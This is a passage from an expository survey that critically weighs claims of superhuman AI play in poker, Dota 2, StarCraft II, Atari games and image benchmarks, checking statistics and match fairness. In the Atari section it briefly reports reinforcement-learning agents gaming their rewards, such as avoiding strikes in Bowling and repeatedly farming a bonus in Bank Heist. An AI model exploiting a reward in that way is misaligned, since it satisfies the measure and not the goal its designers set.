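No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips, which raises the number of decision points in the two-player game to about 10^160. That is too many for CFR to cover, so programs solved a smaller "abstract" game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as one of the allowed sizes.

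Claudico, from Carnegie Mellon University, played this way in Pittsburgh in April and May 2015 against Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, four professionals who specialised in two-player no-limit hold'em. Polk had published a ranking of such specialists that put himself first, Kim second, Li third and apparently Les somewhere in the top ten. He may have been biased in his own favour, but other players also ranked him first.

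Each professional played 20,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers used duplicate scoring, in which two humans in separate rooms played the same deals with the cards reversed. If one human wins $5,000 with aces against the computer's kings, and the computer wins $10,000 with aces against the other human's kings, the computer has made better use of the same cards.

The humans won by about 92 mbb per hand, almost twice the margin a professional hopes for. Even after 80,000 duplicate hands, the result was significant at the 90% level but not at 95% (Ganzfried 2015, *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*).

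Ganzfried, one of Claudico's creators, traces some of its worst hands to rounding bets. In one, Claudico had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but was following a strategy computed for having put in about 7,000. It folded a hand that had about a 33% chance of winning against its opponent's cards, although calling would have been profitable with any chance above about 25%. Allowing more bet sizes would shrink such errors but make the abstract game too big to solve.

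### DeepStack

DeepStack, built mainly at the University of Alberta, avoided this problem by working out a new strategy each time it had to act, starting from the actual cards and bets. It looked ahead only a short way, then used a neural network to estimate the value of each possible hand. The network's inputs were the cards on the table, the size of the pot and the probability of every hand each player might hold. Including these probabilities fixed the flaw in ordinary search, because the value of a situation could change with the players' beliefs. DeepStack's designers trained the main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations that they had solved with CFR.

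Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, prove that if the network's error stays below ε and the program runs T rounds of CFR at each decision, its exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The theorem does not cover the version that played people. To act at human speed, that version considered only two or three bet sizes plus an all-in bet, which breaks one of the proof's assumptions.

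In November and December 2016, DeepStack played 33 self-described professional poker players from 17 countries, recruited by the International Federation of Poker. The organisers asked each player to complete 3,000 hands in four weeks and offered prizes to the top three, with 5,000 Canadian dollars for first place.

Luck would normally obscure differences in skill over a 3,000-hand match, so the team used a correction called AIVAT. When the program gets a pair of aces, AIVAT estimates how much better that is than an average deal and subtracts the difference from the program's result. It does the same for later cards and for the program's random choices, whose probabilities are known. These corrections average to zero, so they remove noise without favouring either side. They cut the standard deviation by 85%, equivalent to playing about 1/0.15² ≈ 44 times as many hands.

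DeepStack won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand over 44,852 hands. After correcting for luck, its win rate was 486 mbb per hand, more than 20 standard errors above zero. Eleven people finished their 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The best human player lost to it by an estimated 70 mbb per hand, which was not statistically significant.

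The size of DeepStack's win is a reason to doubt how strong its opponents were. They lost 486 mbb per hand on average, nearly two-thirds of what a player would lose by folding every hand. The 11 finishers lost 394 on average, which implies that the other 22 lost roughly 740, about as much as if they had always folded. Perhaps some of them lost interest, or gambled wildly because only the top three would win anything. DeepStack clearly beat a group of professionals, but the study doesn't establish that it was better than the best players.

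The team also looked for weaknesses in DeepStack directly. Nobody can compute exact exploitability for a game this large, but *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) had introduced a test that gives a lower bound on exploitability by searching for a strategy that beats the program. The test showed that leading programs of the older type could lose more than 3,000 mbb per hand, four times the loss from always folding. Against DeepStack, the test's strategy lost more than 350 mbb per hand. This result is encouraging, but it is a weaker guarantee than the figure for Cepheus, which is a maximum loss against any opponent, because a winning strategy could exist that the test did not find.

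### Libratus

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon, faced stronger opponents in January 2017. Kim and Les, who had been on the team that beat Claudico, played alongside Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who also specialized in the two-player no-limit game. The four shared a $200,000 prize pool, most of it divided according to how well each did.

Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe three parts to the program:

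- a strategy for the whole game, computed in advance by applying CFR to a simplified version
- a solver that worked out a more detailed strategy during play, usually from the third betting round onwards, and included the opponent's exact bet instead of rounding it
- a program that ran overnight, computing answers to opening-round bet sizes that the humans used often and Libratus had been rounding

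The solver dealt with the kind of error that had hurt Claudico's play. In a small test version of poker, calculating a reply to the actual bet reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb per hand. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls Libratus a neural-network agent, but Libratus's makers describe CFR and tables of regrets, and it was DeepStack that used neural networks.

Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands and beat each of its four opponents individually. The match had 50% more hands than Claudico's, which reduced the effect of luck. The reported p-value is 0.0002, meaning that a program no better than its opponents would rarely do this well. That p-value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb per hand and a true margin of roughly 70 to 225. The calculation assumes that hands are independent and drawn from the same distribution, which is not quite right because the program changed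 overnight and the humans were adapting too. Even so, the result would be in serious doubt only if the true p-value were hundreds of times larger.

Libratus's win was smaller than DeepStack's but is better evidence of superhuman play. Brown and Sandholm note that DeepStack's opponents did not specialize in this form of poker and that DeepStack had not been shown to beat the best earlier programs. Libratus had beaten the previous leading program by 63 mbb per hand. Brown and Sandholm were assessing a rival, but the comparison is fair. DeepStack was the first program to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em with statistical significance, and Libratus was the first to beat top specialists.

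Neither Polk nor Li played Libratus, so the match did not include everyone with a claim to be the best. Kim had also beaten another human specialist, Nick Frame, by a similar margin, 139 mbb per hand over 15,000 hands, though luck matters far more in a match that short. Still, 2017 is a reasonable date for superhuman play at two-player no-limit hold'em, because AI went from losing by 92 mbb per hand to winning by 147 in a year and a half, with two of the same humans playing in both matches. According to Noam Brown, the experts planned to make more overbets, which are bets larger than the pot, after playing Libratus.

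### Pluribus and games with more than two players

People usually play hold'em at tables of more than two, where a player can follow an equilibrium strategy exactly and still lose on average. The strategy's guarantee against this holds only with two players, because whatever one gives up by making a mistake goes to the other. With three, it can go to the third player, and one person's bad play can even cost a second person money.

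Another problem with more than two players is that if they follow different equilibria, their combined strategies may not form one. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a game where players pick points on a ring, each wanting to be as far as possible from the others. With three players, 12, 4 and 8 o'clock is an equilibrium, and so is 9, 1 and 5. If the first player follows one arrangement and the second player follows the other, they can end up next to each other at 12 and 1. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, one player's strategy from any equilibrium and the other's from any other equilibrium always form an equilibrium. With more than two players, finding an equilibrium is also very hard in general, and CFR is no longer guaranteed to approach one.

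Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm built for six-player no-limit hold'em, used CFR anyway. It computed a basic strategy through self-play, without using human games, then improved on it by searching during play. Where the search stopped, Pluribus allowed every player to continue with either the basic strategy or a variant that folded, called or raised more often. In rock-paper-scissors, a plan of always playing rock would then score badly, because the opponent could switch to paper. Computing the basic strategy took eight days on a single 64-core server and cost an estimated $144 in rented computing time, excluding the research behind it.

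With no theoretical guarantee, the evidence has to come from the table. Brown and Sandholm ran two experiments of 10,000 hands each, both with AIVAT:

- **Five humans and one Pluribus.** Thirteen professionals took turns over 12 days. Each had won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25.
- **One human and five copies of Pluribus.** Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each. Carnegie Mellon University notes that Elias held the record for World Poker Tour titles and that Ferguson had won six World Series of Poker events. Pluribus beat them by 32 mbb per hand on average, with a standard error of 15. The copies did not know whom they were playing and could not collude.

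The p-values were 0.028 and 0.014, both from one-tailed tests, which count only results in the program's favour. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from about −1 to 97 mbb, so that experiment alone does not quite rule out breaking even. The two experiments together are more convincing, because if Pluribus had only been breaking even, the chance of results at least this good in both would be 0.028 × 0.014, or about 1 in 2,500.

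Pluribus beat its opponents on average, but one of the 13 players in the first experiment may have been doing as well as Pluribus or better. That experiment was too short, and the human results too noisy, to measure any individual's win rate. In the second experiment, Elias lost 40 mbb per hand (p = 0.033), while Ferguson's loss of 25 mbb per hand could easily have been luck. Brown called six-player poker the game's "final milestone" in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. Pluribus was probably superhuman, but the evidence is weaker than for Libratus, and much weaker than for Cepheus.

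## Exhibition matches and public rankings in video games

In a real-time video game, unlike in poker, both sides act at once and play doesn't pause while they think, so a good decision that comes half a second late may be useless. In the late 2010s, OpenAI reached professional level at Dota 2 and DeepMind did so at StarCraft II, both games with large audiences and prize money.

A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's program chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times per game, compared with about 150 in Go. Each team of five sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so it has to guess what the other side is doing elsewhere. StarCraft II is usually played one against one, but each player directs up to hundreds of units, and a single decision (what to do, with which units, where and when) has about 10^26 possibilities. A tree search like AlphaGo's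 is impractical at this scale. During a game, the programs described here do no lookahead, and a policy network picks each action directly.

Video games also test speed and aim, and a program can win on these alone, much as Watson beat its opponents to the buzzer. Go doesn't test them, so a human assistant could place AlphaGo's stones without the match being considered unfair.

### Making a match fair

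Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven ways in which a match between a person and a machine can be unfair:

- **Input:** one side receives more information, or receives it in a more convenient form.
- **Output:** one side can act faster, more precisely or in more ways.
- **Experience:** one side has practised more.
- **Knowledge:** one side can draw on material that others compiled, such as opening books or records of the opponent's games.
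- **Compute:** one side has more computing power, though nobody knows how to measure this for a brain.
- **Psychology:** nerves and fatigue affect only one side.
- **Common sense:** one side knows things from outside the game, for instance that fire is dangerous. This usually favours the human.

In contests between people, organisers usually regulate only input and output, and treat the rest as part of a player's skill. Canaan and colleagues rightly conclude that a completely fair match would need a machine that was practically a human being, with a human past, but a match only has to be fair enough to support the claim being made. If the claim is that a program has better strategy, its designers should limit its speed and aim to human levels, show it only what a player can see on a screen, and have it play the full game. They should also let the human players study its earlier games, as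 Kasparov wanted to do with Deep Blue.

### Super Smash Bros. and Quake III

In Super Smash Bros. Melee, a 2001 Nintendo fighting game, players try to knock each other out of the arena. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained a program by self-play for two weeks and took it to two major tournaments. They report results against ten professionals ranked between 16th and 70th. The program outscored each of them in knockouts, 65 to 36 in total.

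The match was unfair because the program read positions and speeds directly from the game's memory and reacted in 33 milliseconds, while people need more than 200. Firoiu and colleagues also trained versions with a built-in delay. These stayed fairly strong with a delay of 2 or 4 frames but got much worse at around 6 to 10 frames, which is roughly human reaction time or less. This may be partly because a delay separates each action further from its reward, which makes learning harder.

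The contest was also small, with everyone playing the same one of 26 characters on the same stage. The program beat its highest-ranked opponent, whom some people considered the world's best player of that character, by four knockouts to two. That is about one tournament game, which ends at four knockouts. Another player discovered that if he crouched at the edge of the stage, the program would not attack and would eventually fall off the other side. The program outscored ten strong professionals, but under conditions that heavily favoured it, so the results do not support the claim in the paper's title to have beaten the world's best.

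DeepMind's agents for Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter, had a fairer interface. They played capture the flag, in which each team tries to steal the other's flag and carry it home. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) gave the agents only the pixels of a player's view and the game points, and had them act through a simulated gamepad. The researchers trained 30 agents together, as teammates and opponents, on randomly generated maps for about 450,000 five-minute games, or more than four years of play. Each agent adjusted how much it rewarded itself for events such as picking up a flag, and altered copies of successful agents replaced the weak ones.

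On maps new to both sides, a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans with experience in first-person games. In a separate study, two professional games testers spent 12 hours playing against the same pair of agents to look for weaknesses, and still won only 25% of games and drew 6%.

The agents still reacted faster and aimed better than the humans, responding to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds rather than 559 and hitting with 80% of their shots rather than 48%. Humans did better at long range, perhaps because they saw a sharper picture. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people did. Better aim therefore explains only part of the gap, though the agents kept their faster reactions in this test. The results clearly support a claim of human-level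 play, but not of superhuman play, because the agents faced professional game testers rather than the best tournament players.

### OpenAI Five

Each Dota 2 player controls one character, called a hero, who collects gold, buys items and fights. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a network of about 159 million weights. Five copies of the network each controlled one hero. At every step, a copy received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible game and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero.

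The network learned through reinforcement learning and self-play. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. It is hard to tell from a win after 20,000 decisions which of them were good, so OpenAI also gave the network smaller rewards for gaining gold or destroying towers and penalized it when a hero died.

Individual rewards can make players selfish. OpenAI therefore replaced hero i's own reward, ρ(i), with

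r(i) = (1 − τ) · ρ(i) + τ · ρ̄

where ρ̄ is the team's average reward and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that OpenAI called team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 5 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 1. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 and each teammate receives 0.3. With τ at 1, all five receive 1. Training started at the low value, which made it easier for each hero to learn the basics of fighting, and rose to full sharing later.

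By the final match, OpenAI had updated the network about 7 million times, using 1 to 3 million steps of play for each update. Each step covers 0.133 seconds, so the network trained on tens of thousands of years of Dota, even allowing for steps that were used twice. Each simulated game ran at half its normal speed, so OpenAI could fit this much play into ten months only by running a huge number of games at once.

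OpenAI Five never played the full game of Dota 2. The game had 117 heroes at the time, but the program could handle only 17, which allowed 4.9 million possible match-ups between two teams of five instead of about 2 × 10^16. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once. The program followed simple hand-written rules to choose which items to buy and which abilities to improve.

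The small pool of heroes gave OpenAI Five an advantage before play began. The teams take turns choosing heroes, and the program could estimate its chance of winning with every possible line-up, which would be impossible with all 117 heroes. In the first game against the world champions, the humans' first choice raised the program's estimate of its chances from 52.8% to 65.1%. The champions were used to choosing from a much larger pool, so the restriction probably hurt them more.

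These are its main matches from August 2018 onwards:

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and semi-professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Two professional teams at The International | 0–2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
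| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

The two losses at The International, Dota's largest tournament, came days after OpenAI gave up a convenient rule change that gave each hero its own invulnerable courier to fetch items. In the normal game of the time, a team shared one vulnerable courier. The program was also poor at recovering once it fell behind. All five of its losses in the table lasted more than 35 minutes.

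OpenAI Five's 2–0 win over OG is weak evidence on its own, because a team equal to OG would win 2–0 a quarter of the time. Its run of 12 straight wins from October is much stronger evidence, since a team equal to its opponents would manage that once in 4,096 attempts. But ten of those wins came against teams that were not champions, so the streak shows that OpenAI Five was better than typical professional teams and is weaker evidence that it was better than the best one.

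OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, or 0.6%. But the human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes right after choosing heroes. It lost about 1% of the games that players finished. At one point Berner and colleagues write that it defeated 99.4% of human players, but that figure is the share of games it won.

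According to Canaan and colleagues, one team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. If a team had a 1% chance of winning each game, ten straight wins by luck would be practically impossible, so this team must have been exceptionally strong or have found a method that worked repeatedly. Either way, some humans could beat OpenAI Five consistently within days of getting access to it.

Critics complained most about the interface. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, close to the typical human time of 250. But it received the health and position of every visible unit at every step, whereas a person has to click on units one at a time to see some of this. It could also select a target exactly, without moving a mouse. An article in Motherboard, quoted by Canaan and colleagues, compared it to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". "Telepathy" is less of an exaggeration than it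 sounds, because each copy of the network received a summary of what the other four were processing, while human teammates have to talk to share information.

Berner and colleagues argue that these differences do not bias the comparison much, but that is hard to accept for team fights, where five players have to combine their abilities within a fraction of a second. Mike Cook, a games researcher cited by Canaan and colleagues, pointed to coordinated moves like these that looked impossible for humans.

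OpenAI later trained a new version from scratch, called Rerun, which won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. That win rate corresponds to a lead of over 600 Elo points, though games between such similar programs probably exaggerate the gap, as they did for versions of AlphaGo. Rerun may have been superhuman at the 17-hero game even if OpenAI Five was not.

OpenAI can still claim to have built the first system to beat reigning world champions at an esport, meaning a video game with professional competition. The claim to superhuman performance is plausible only for the restricted version of Dota 2, and nothing supports it for the game as people normally play it.

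### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, each player builds an economy and an army while trying to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and strategies. AI researchers had run competitions for StarCraft programs for about a decade, but no program had beaten a professional.

DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, first learned by imitating people. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained it on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, as they describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. It then improved through reinforcement learning, which rewarded winning, penalized straying far from human habits and, in some games, rewarded following a strategy taken from a human game.

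Ordinary self-play works badly in StarCraft because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program can keep switching between them without getting better. DeepMind's answer was a league of opponents with three kinds of member:

- **Main agents**, one per race, were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played against themselves and against saved copies of everyone in the league.
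- **Main exploiters** trained to beat the main agents, so that the main agents would have to fix their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that nobody in the league could handle.

Main agents spent more time on opponents that gave them trouble. In half of its games, a main agent A met a saved opponent B with probability proportional to

(1 − P[A beats B])^p

where p is a constant. With p = 2, an opponent that A beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one that A beats 90% of the time gets 0.01, so A meets the first 25 times as often. It never meets an opponent that it always beats.

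The league worked as intended. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving exploiters, but only about 200 among the main agents. Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. Each agent learned from 16,000 matches running at once, on the order of a thousand years of play.

DeepMind first tested an early version of AlphaStar in December 2018, in two private five-game series against the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. It won all ten games. The conditions explain this better than luck does, since an equal player would win all ten only once in 1,024 attempts. The games used one map and one race, and TLO was not playing the race he uses professionally.

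The main dispute was over AlphaStar's view of the map and how fast it could act. People see a small part of the map at a time and have to move the camera to see the rest. The early AlphaStar received details of every visible unit on the map at once, and it had looser limits on its rate of action than later versions. Critics thought it won by controlling many units at once with inhuman efficiency. DeepMind then built a prototype that had to move a camera, and it lost a live game to MaNa. One loss by a prototype proves little, but DeepMind later confirmed, in an experiment on a simplified version of the program, that the unrestricted view had helped, as critics had said.

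The final version had stricter limits:

- It had to use a camera, although it could still select its own units anywhere on the map.
- It could take at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds. During its public games it averaged between 200 and 260 actions a minute, depending on the race, while its human opponents averaged between 230 and 320.
- About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action, and it typically waited 370 milliseconds before observing again.

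Capping the number of actions does not remove a computer's advantage in precision, because people waste many clicks and programs don't have to. TLO judged that AlphaStar's control "doesn't feel superhuman" under the new limits. He co-wrote the paper, so his judgment is not independent, but he had played the earlier version and was well placed to notice the difference. In terms of input and output, this was the fairest test of a program at a major esport in the 2010s.

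In 2019 AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service, which matches players of similar strength and rates them on a scale like Elo's. Its ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three were in Grandmaster, the highest of seven leagues, and above 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) called the system the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport "without any game restrictions". This is nearly right. AlphaStar played on only four of the seven maps then in use, though human players can also exclude some maps.

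Grandmaster rank is high-human, because a superhuman program would have to be better than everyone. About 90,000 players held a rank on the European server where AlphaStar played. If it was above 99.8% of them, around 180 people were still above it in Europe alone. TLO was apparently among the stronger players, with a rating of 6,336. Battle.net's formula for the chance that a player rated r beats one rated s is approximately

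P(win) = Φ((r − s) / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, AlphaStar would beat TLO in 46% of games with Protoss, 31% with Terran and 19% with Zerg. The early version had beaten him 5–0, which shows how much the conditions of that exhibition mattered.

The final version played only 30 games with each race, which would fix a rating only to within about 250 points either way, even if all the games were evenly matched. AlphaStar's Protoss play could therefore have been somewhat better than TLO's, but that would still be far from demonstrating a lead over the best players in the world.

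AlphaStar played its ladder games anonymously, which made them a fair sample of ordinary play but also kept opponents from preparing for it. During an earlier round of testing, DeepMind stopped the games after players identified the program's account. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings do not directly measure how AlphaStar would do against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

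## Scores compared with a human baseline: Atari, images, speech and text

Many claims of human-level or superhuman performance in the 2010s were based on test scores rather than head-to-head matches. Researchers chose a fixed test, recorded how well some people did on it, and announced when a program scored higher. This method works for tasks that have no champions to challenge, such as labelling photographs, and anyone can repeat the measurement.

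### DQN and the games tester

In 2015 DeepMind tested a program called DQN (deep Q-network) on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. DQN received the screen pixels, the score, the number of lives left and the number of available actions. It had to learn what the actions did.

The network takes in the four most recent frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels in shades of grey. For each possible action a, it puts out a number Q(s, a), its estimate of the points still to come if the program takes that action in situation s and plays well afterwards. Training moves this estimate towards

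r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the action earned, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over all the actions available there. The constant γ, set to 0.99, makes later points count slightly less. If an action earns 1 point and the best estimate for the next situation is 10, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. As in TD-Gammon, each estimate learns from the one after it.

This kind of training easily becomes unstable with a large network, so DeepMind made two changes. DQN stored its last million frames of experience and learned from random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too alike to be useful together. It also computed the targets with an older copy of the network, so the targets did not shift with every update. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance got much worse without the stored experience.

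DeepMind used the same design and settings for all 49 games but trained a new network for each, so the network that played Breakout could not play Pong. Each network trained on about 38 days' worth of play.

To compare games with different scoring systems, researchers convert each score to a scale on which random play is 0% and a human reference is 100%:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

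DQN beat earlier learning programs in 43 of the 49 games, and in more than half it scored above 75% on this scale. In Breakout it learned to tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounced behind the bricks and knocked them out from the back. DeepMind described DQN's overall level as comparable to that of a professional games tester.

The games tester was a professional in the sense of being paid to try out games, which doesn't require being especially good at any of them. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes each, with the sound off. The human score is the average of those rounds, a reasonable estimate of what a competent newcomer can do in an afternoon.

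Even this figure is less fixed than it looks. DeepMind's 2015 results, reproduced in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021), give the tester 4,076 points at a game called Name This Game, 2,292 for random play and 7,257 for DQN. Later tables credit the tester with 8,049 points, including the one published by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* The same DQN score then gives two very different results:

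(7,257 − 2,292) / (4,076 − 2,292) ≈ 278%

(7,257 − 2,292) / (8,049 − 2,292) ≈ 86%

DQN was either nearly three times as good as the human or slightly worse, depending on the table. Researchers still use the tester's scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses them as its 100% mark, with a Pong score of 14.6 points, compared with 9.3 in the 2015 results.

### Rainbow and the world records

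By 2017 a program called Rainbow, which combined six improvements to DQN, had a median normalised score of about 200%. This means that in half the games, Rainbow's margin over random play was at least twice the tester's. People often called results like this superhuman.

Toromanoff and colleagues checked this against the world records listed on Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps video-game scores. They found records for 58 of the 61 games they studied. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the median world record was about 4,400%.

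Space Invaders shows what this does to a typical result. Random play earns 148 points and the tester earned 1,668.7. Rainbow scored 18,789, according to Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, so its normalised score is

(18,789 − 148) / (1,668.7 − 148) ≈ 1,226%

or about 12 times the tester's. The world record is 621,535. With the record as the 100% mark, Rainbow's score becomes

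(18,789 − 148) / (621,535 − 148) ≈ 3.0%

The agent is the same in both comparisons, and only the human baseline differs. Across all 58 games, Toromanoff and colleagues found that Rainbow's published scores reached a median of 4.2% of the way from random play to the record. Dividing the two medians gives a similar figure, 200/4,400 ≈ 4.5%, though the two calculations need not agree.

Rainbow beat the record in two games by their count. The scores Fan lists would make it three (Assault, Star Gunner and Up 'n Down). Either way, it fell short in at least 55 of the 58 games.

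The new baseline is unfair to agents in some ways. A world record is somebody's best game, while an agent's score is an average over many games. Record holders often played for hours, but the usual Atari test stops an agent after 30 minutes. Points are also a poor measure of skill in games where a good player can survive almost indefinitely, because playing ten times as long earns ten times as many points. So a score of 3% doesn't mean Rainbow had 3% of the record holder's ability.

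The time limit explains little. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules. They made the simulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, which stops an agent from succeeding by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. They also let it use all 18 joystick actions rather than only the useful ones, and stopped telling it when it had lost a life. With a 30-minute limit, its median score was 2.6% and it beat one record. Without a limit, its median rose only to 2.8% and it beat three records.

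Some failures were unrelated to time. DQN and Rainbow capped every reward at 1 point during training to keep the numbers manageable across games. In Bowling, this made a strike worth no more than a single pin, so Rainbow learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. In Bank Heist, an agent found that a bonus reappeared whenever it changed level, and spent the rest of the game collecting it.

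### Agent57

At the end of the decade, the best agents still scored below the human tester in a few of the 57 standard Atari games. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of each game and uses it to plan ahead, outscored the tester in 51, and another agent, R2D2, did so in 52. In the remaining games, they often learned almost nothing.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before earning any points, so an agent that explores at random rarely finds out what to aim for. In Skiing, missing a gate adds a five-second penalty, but the agent learns of it only at the end of the run, when it is hard to tell which action caused it.

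Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, dealt with both by training 32 ways of playing at once. Each one maximises

game reward + β · novelty reward

where the novelty reward is larger for situations unlike those the agent has seen before. A high β makes the agent explore, and a β near zero makes it play for points. Each way of playing also has its own γ, between 0.99 and 0.9999. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.99^1000, or about 1/23,000 of its value, so the agent practically ignores it. With γ at 0.9999, it keeps about 90% of its value. A separate part of the program keeps track of which settings have recently earned the most points and uses those more often.

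Agent57 was the first learning agent to score above the standard human baseline in all 57 games of the Atari benchmark. According to Fan, it trained for the equivalent of 52.7 years of play.

The baseline was still the games tester, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledged that it might underestimate what people can do. They treated it as a mark of reasonable performance, which seems right. Agent57's results are much more uneven when compared with the world records. The agent's scores below come from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), and Toromanoff and colleagues collected the records.

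| Game | Games tester | Agent57 | World record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 742 | 49,198 | 8,647 |
| Battle Zone | 37,188 | 868,540 | 801,000 |
| Bowling | 161 | 240 | 300 |
| Berzerk | 2,630 | 31,565 | 1,057,940 |
| Asteroids | 47,389 | 105,058 | 10,506,650 |

Agent57's average score is above the human record in three of the first 12 games alphabetically, and in one of those, Alien, the lead is under 1%. In Boxing it averages 99.93 points and the record is the maximum of 100, so failing to beat a record does not always mean playing worse than a person. The record in Assault is so low compared with agents' scores that perhaps few people have seriously tried to break it, so beating it may not mean playing better than a person could.

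Fan counted at least 35 world records that the leading agents had not broken. Fan and Xiao's own agent, described in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022), broke 22 records with about 38 days of play per game, but they still thought that superhuman Atari agents were a long way off. So by 2020 learning agents were superhuman at some Atari games, but not at Atari in general.

### Traffic signs and ImageNet

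One of the first claims that neural networks had outperformed people was about recognising German traffic signs. The test has 12,630 images of 43 kinds of sign, with each image cropped to show little else. In *Multi-Column Deep Neural Network for Traffic Sign Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2012) combined the outputs of 25 networks and labelled 99.46% of the images correctly. The people tested by the benchmark's organisers averaged 98.84%, and the best of them scored 99.22%.

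These figures correspond to about 68 errors for the machine, 147 for the average person and 99 for the best one. The program beat everyone the organisers tested, which is true of few other results in this section. But the people were not specialists, and many of the images are tiny or blurred. A driver approaching a real sign sees it grow larger and has the rest of the road for context. The result is good evidence about sorting small cropped pictures, but it doesn't show whether a machine could find and read signs from a moving car better than a person.

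ImageNet was a harder test and became much more famous. In its main contest, a program picked five of 1,000 categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as correct if any of the five matched the official label. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won.

ImageNet had no existing experts to test, so two researchers practised on a few hundred images at most and then took the test themselves. Andrej Karpathy got 5.1% of 1,500 images wrong, while the other researcher, who had practised less, got 12% of 258 wrong. Karpathy's 5.1% became known as "human performance" on ImageNet.

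In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, which has "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its subtitle. But a score based on 1,500 images is uncertain. The standard error is

√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.57 percentage points

so a 95% confidence interval for Karpathy's error rate runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. An error rate of 4.94% is well inside it. The same team's next network had an error rate of about 4.5%, which is also inside, and a combination of several such networks then reached 3.57%, which is not. By the end of 2015, then, machines had probably surpassed Karpathy at this test. Whether they had surpassed the best humans is another matter, because nobody knew how well the best humans would do.

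AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) acknowledges this gap, though it still calls error rates below 5.1% "superhuman". The group also gave the test to five untrained people, with no time limit. They got between 74% and 89% of images right. Their median was 81%, an error rate of 19%, which AlexNet had already beaten in 2012. The choice of human baseline therefore shifts the date of "human-level" performance by about three years, even without considering the best human performers.

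Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, ran a more careful comparison with five trained people. They first corrected a flaw in the scoring. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a mug, but the official label names only one of them, and a program can learn which one the labels usually name. To correct this, they had people go through 40,000 images and record every valid label.

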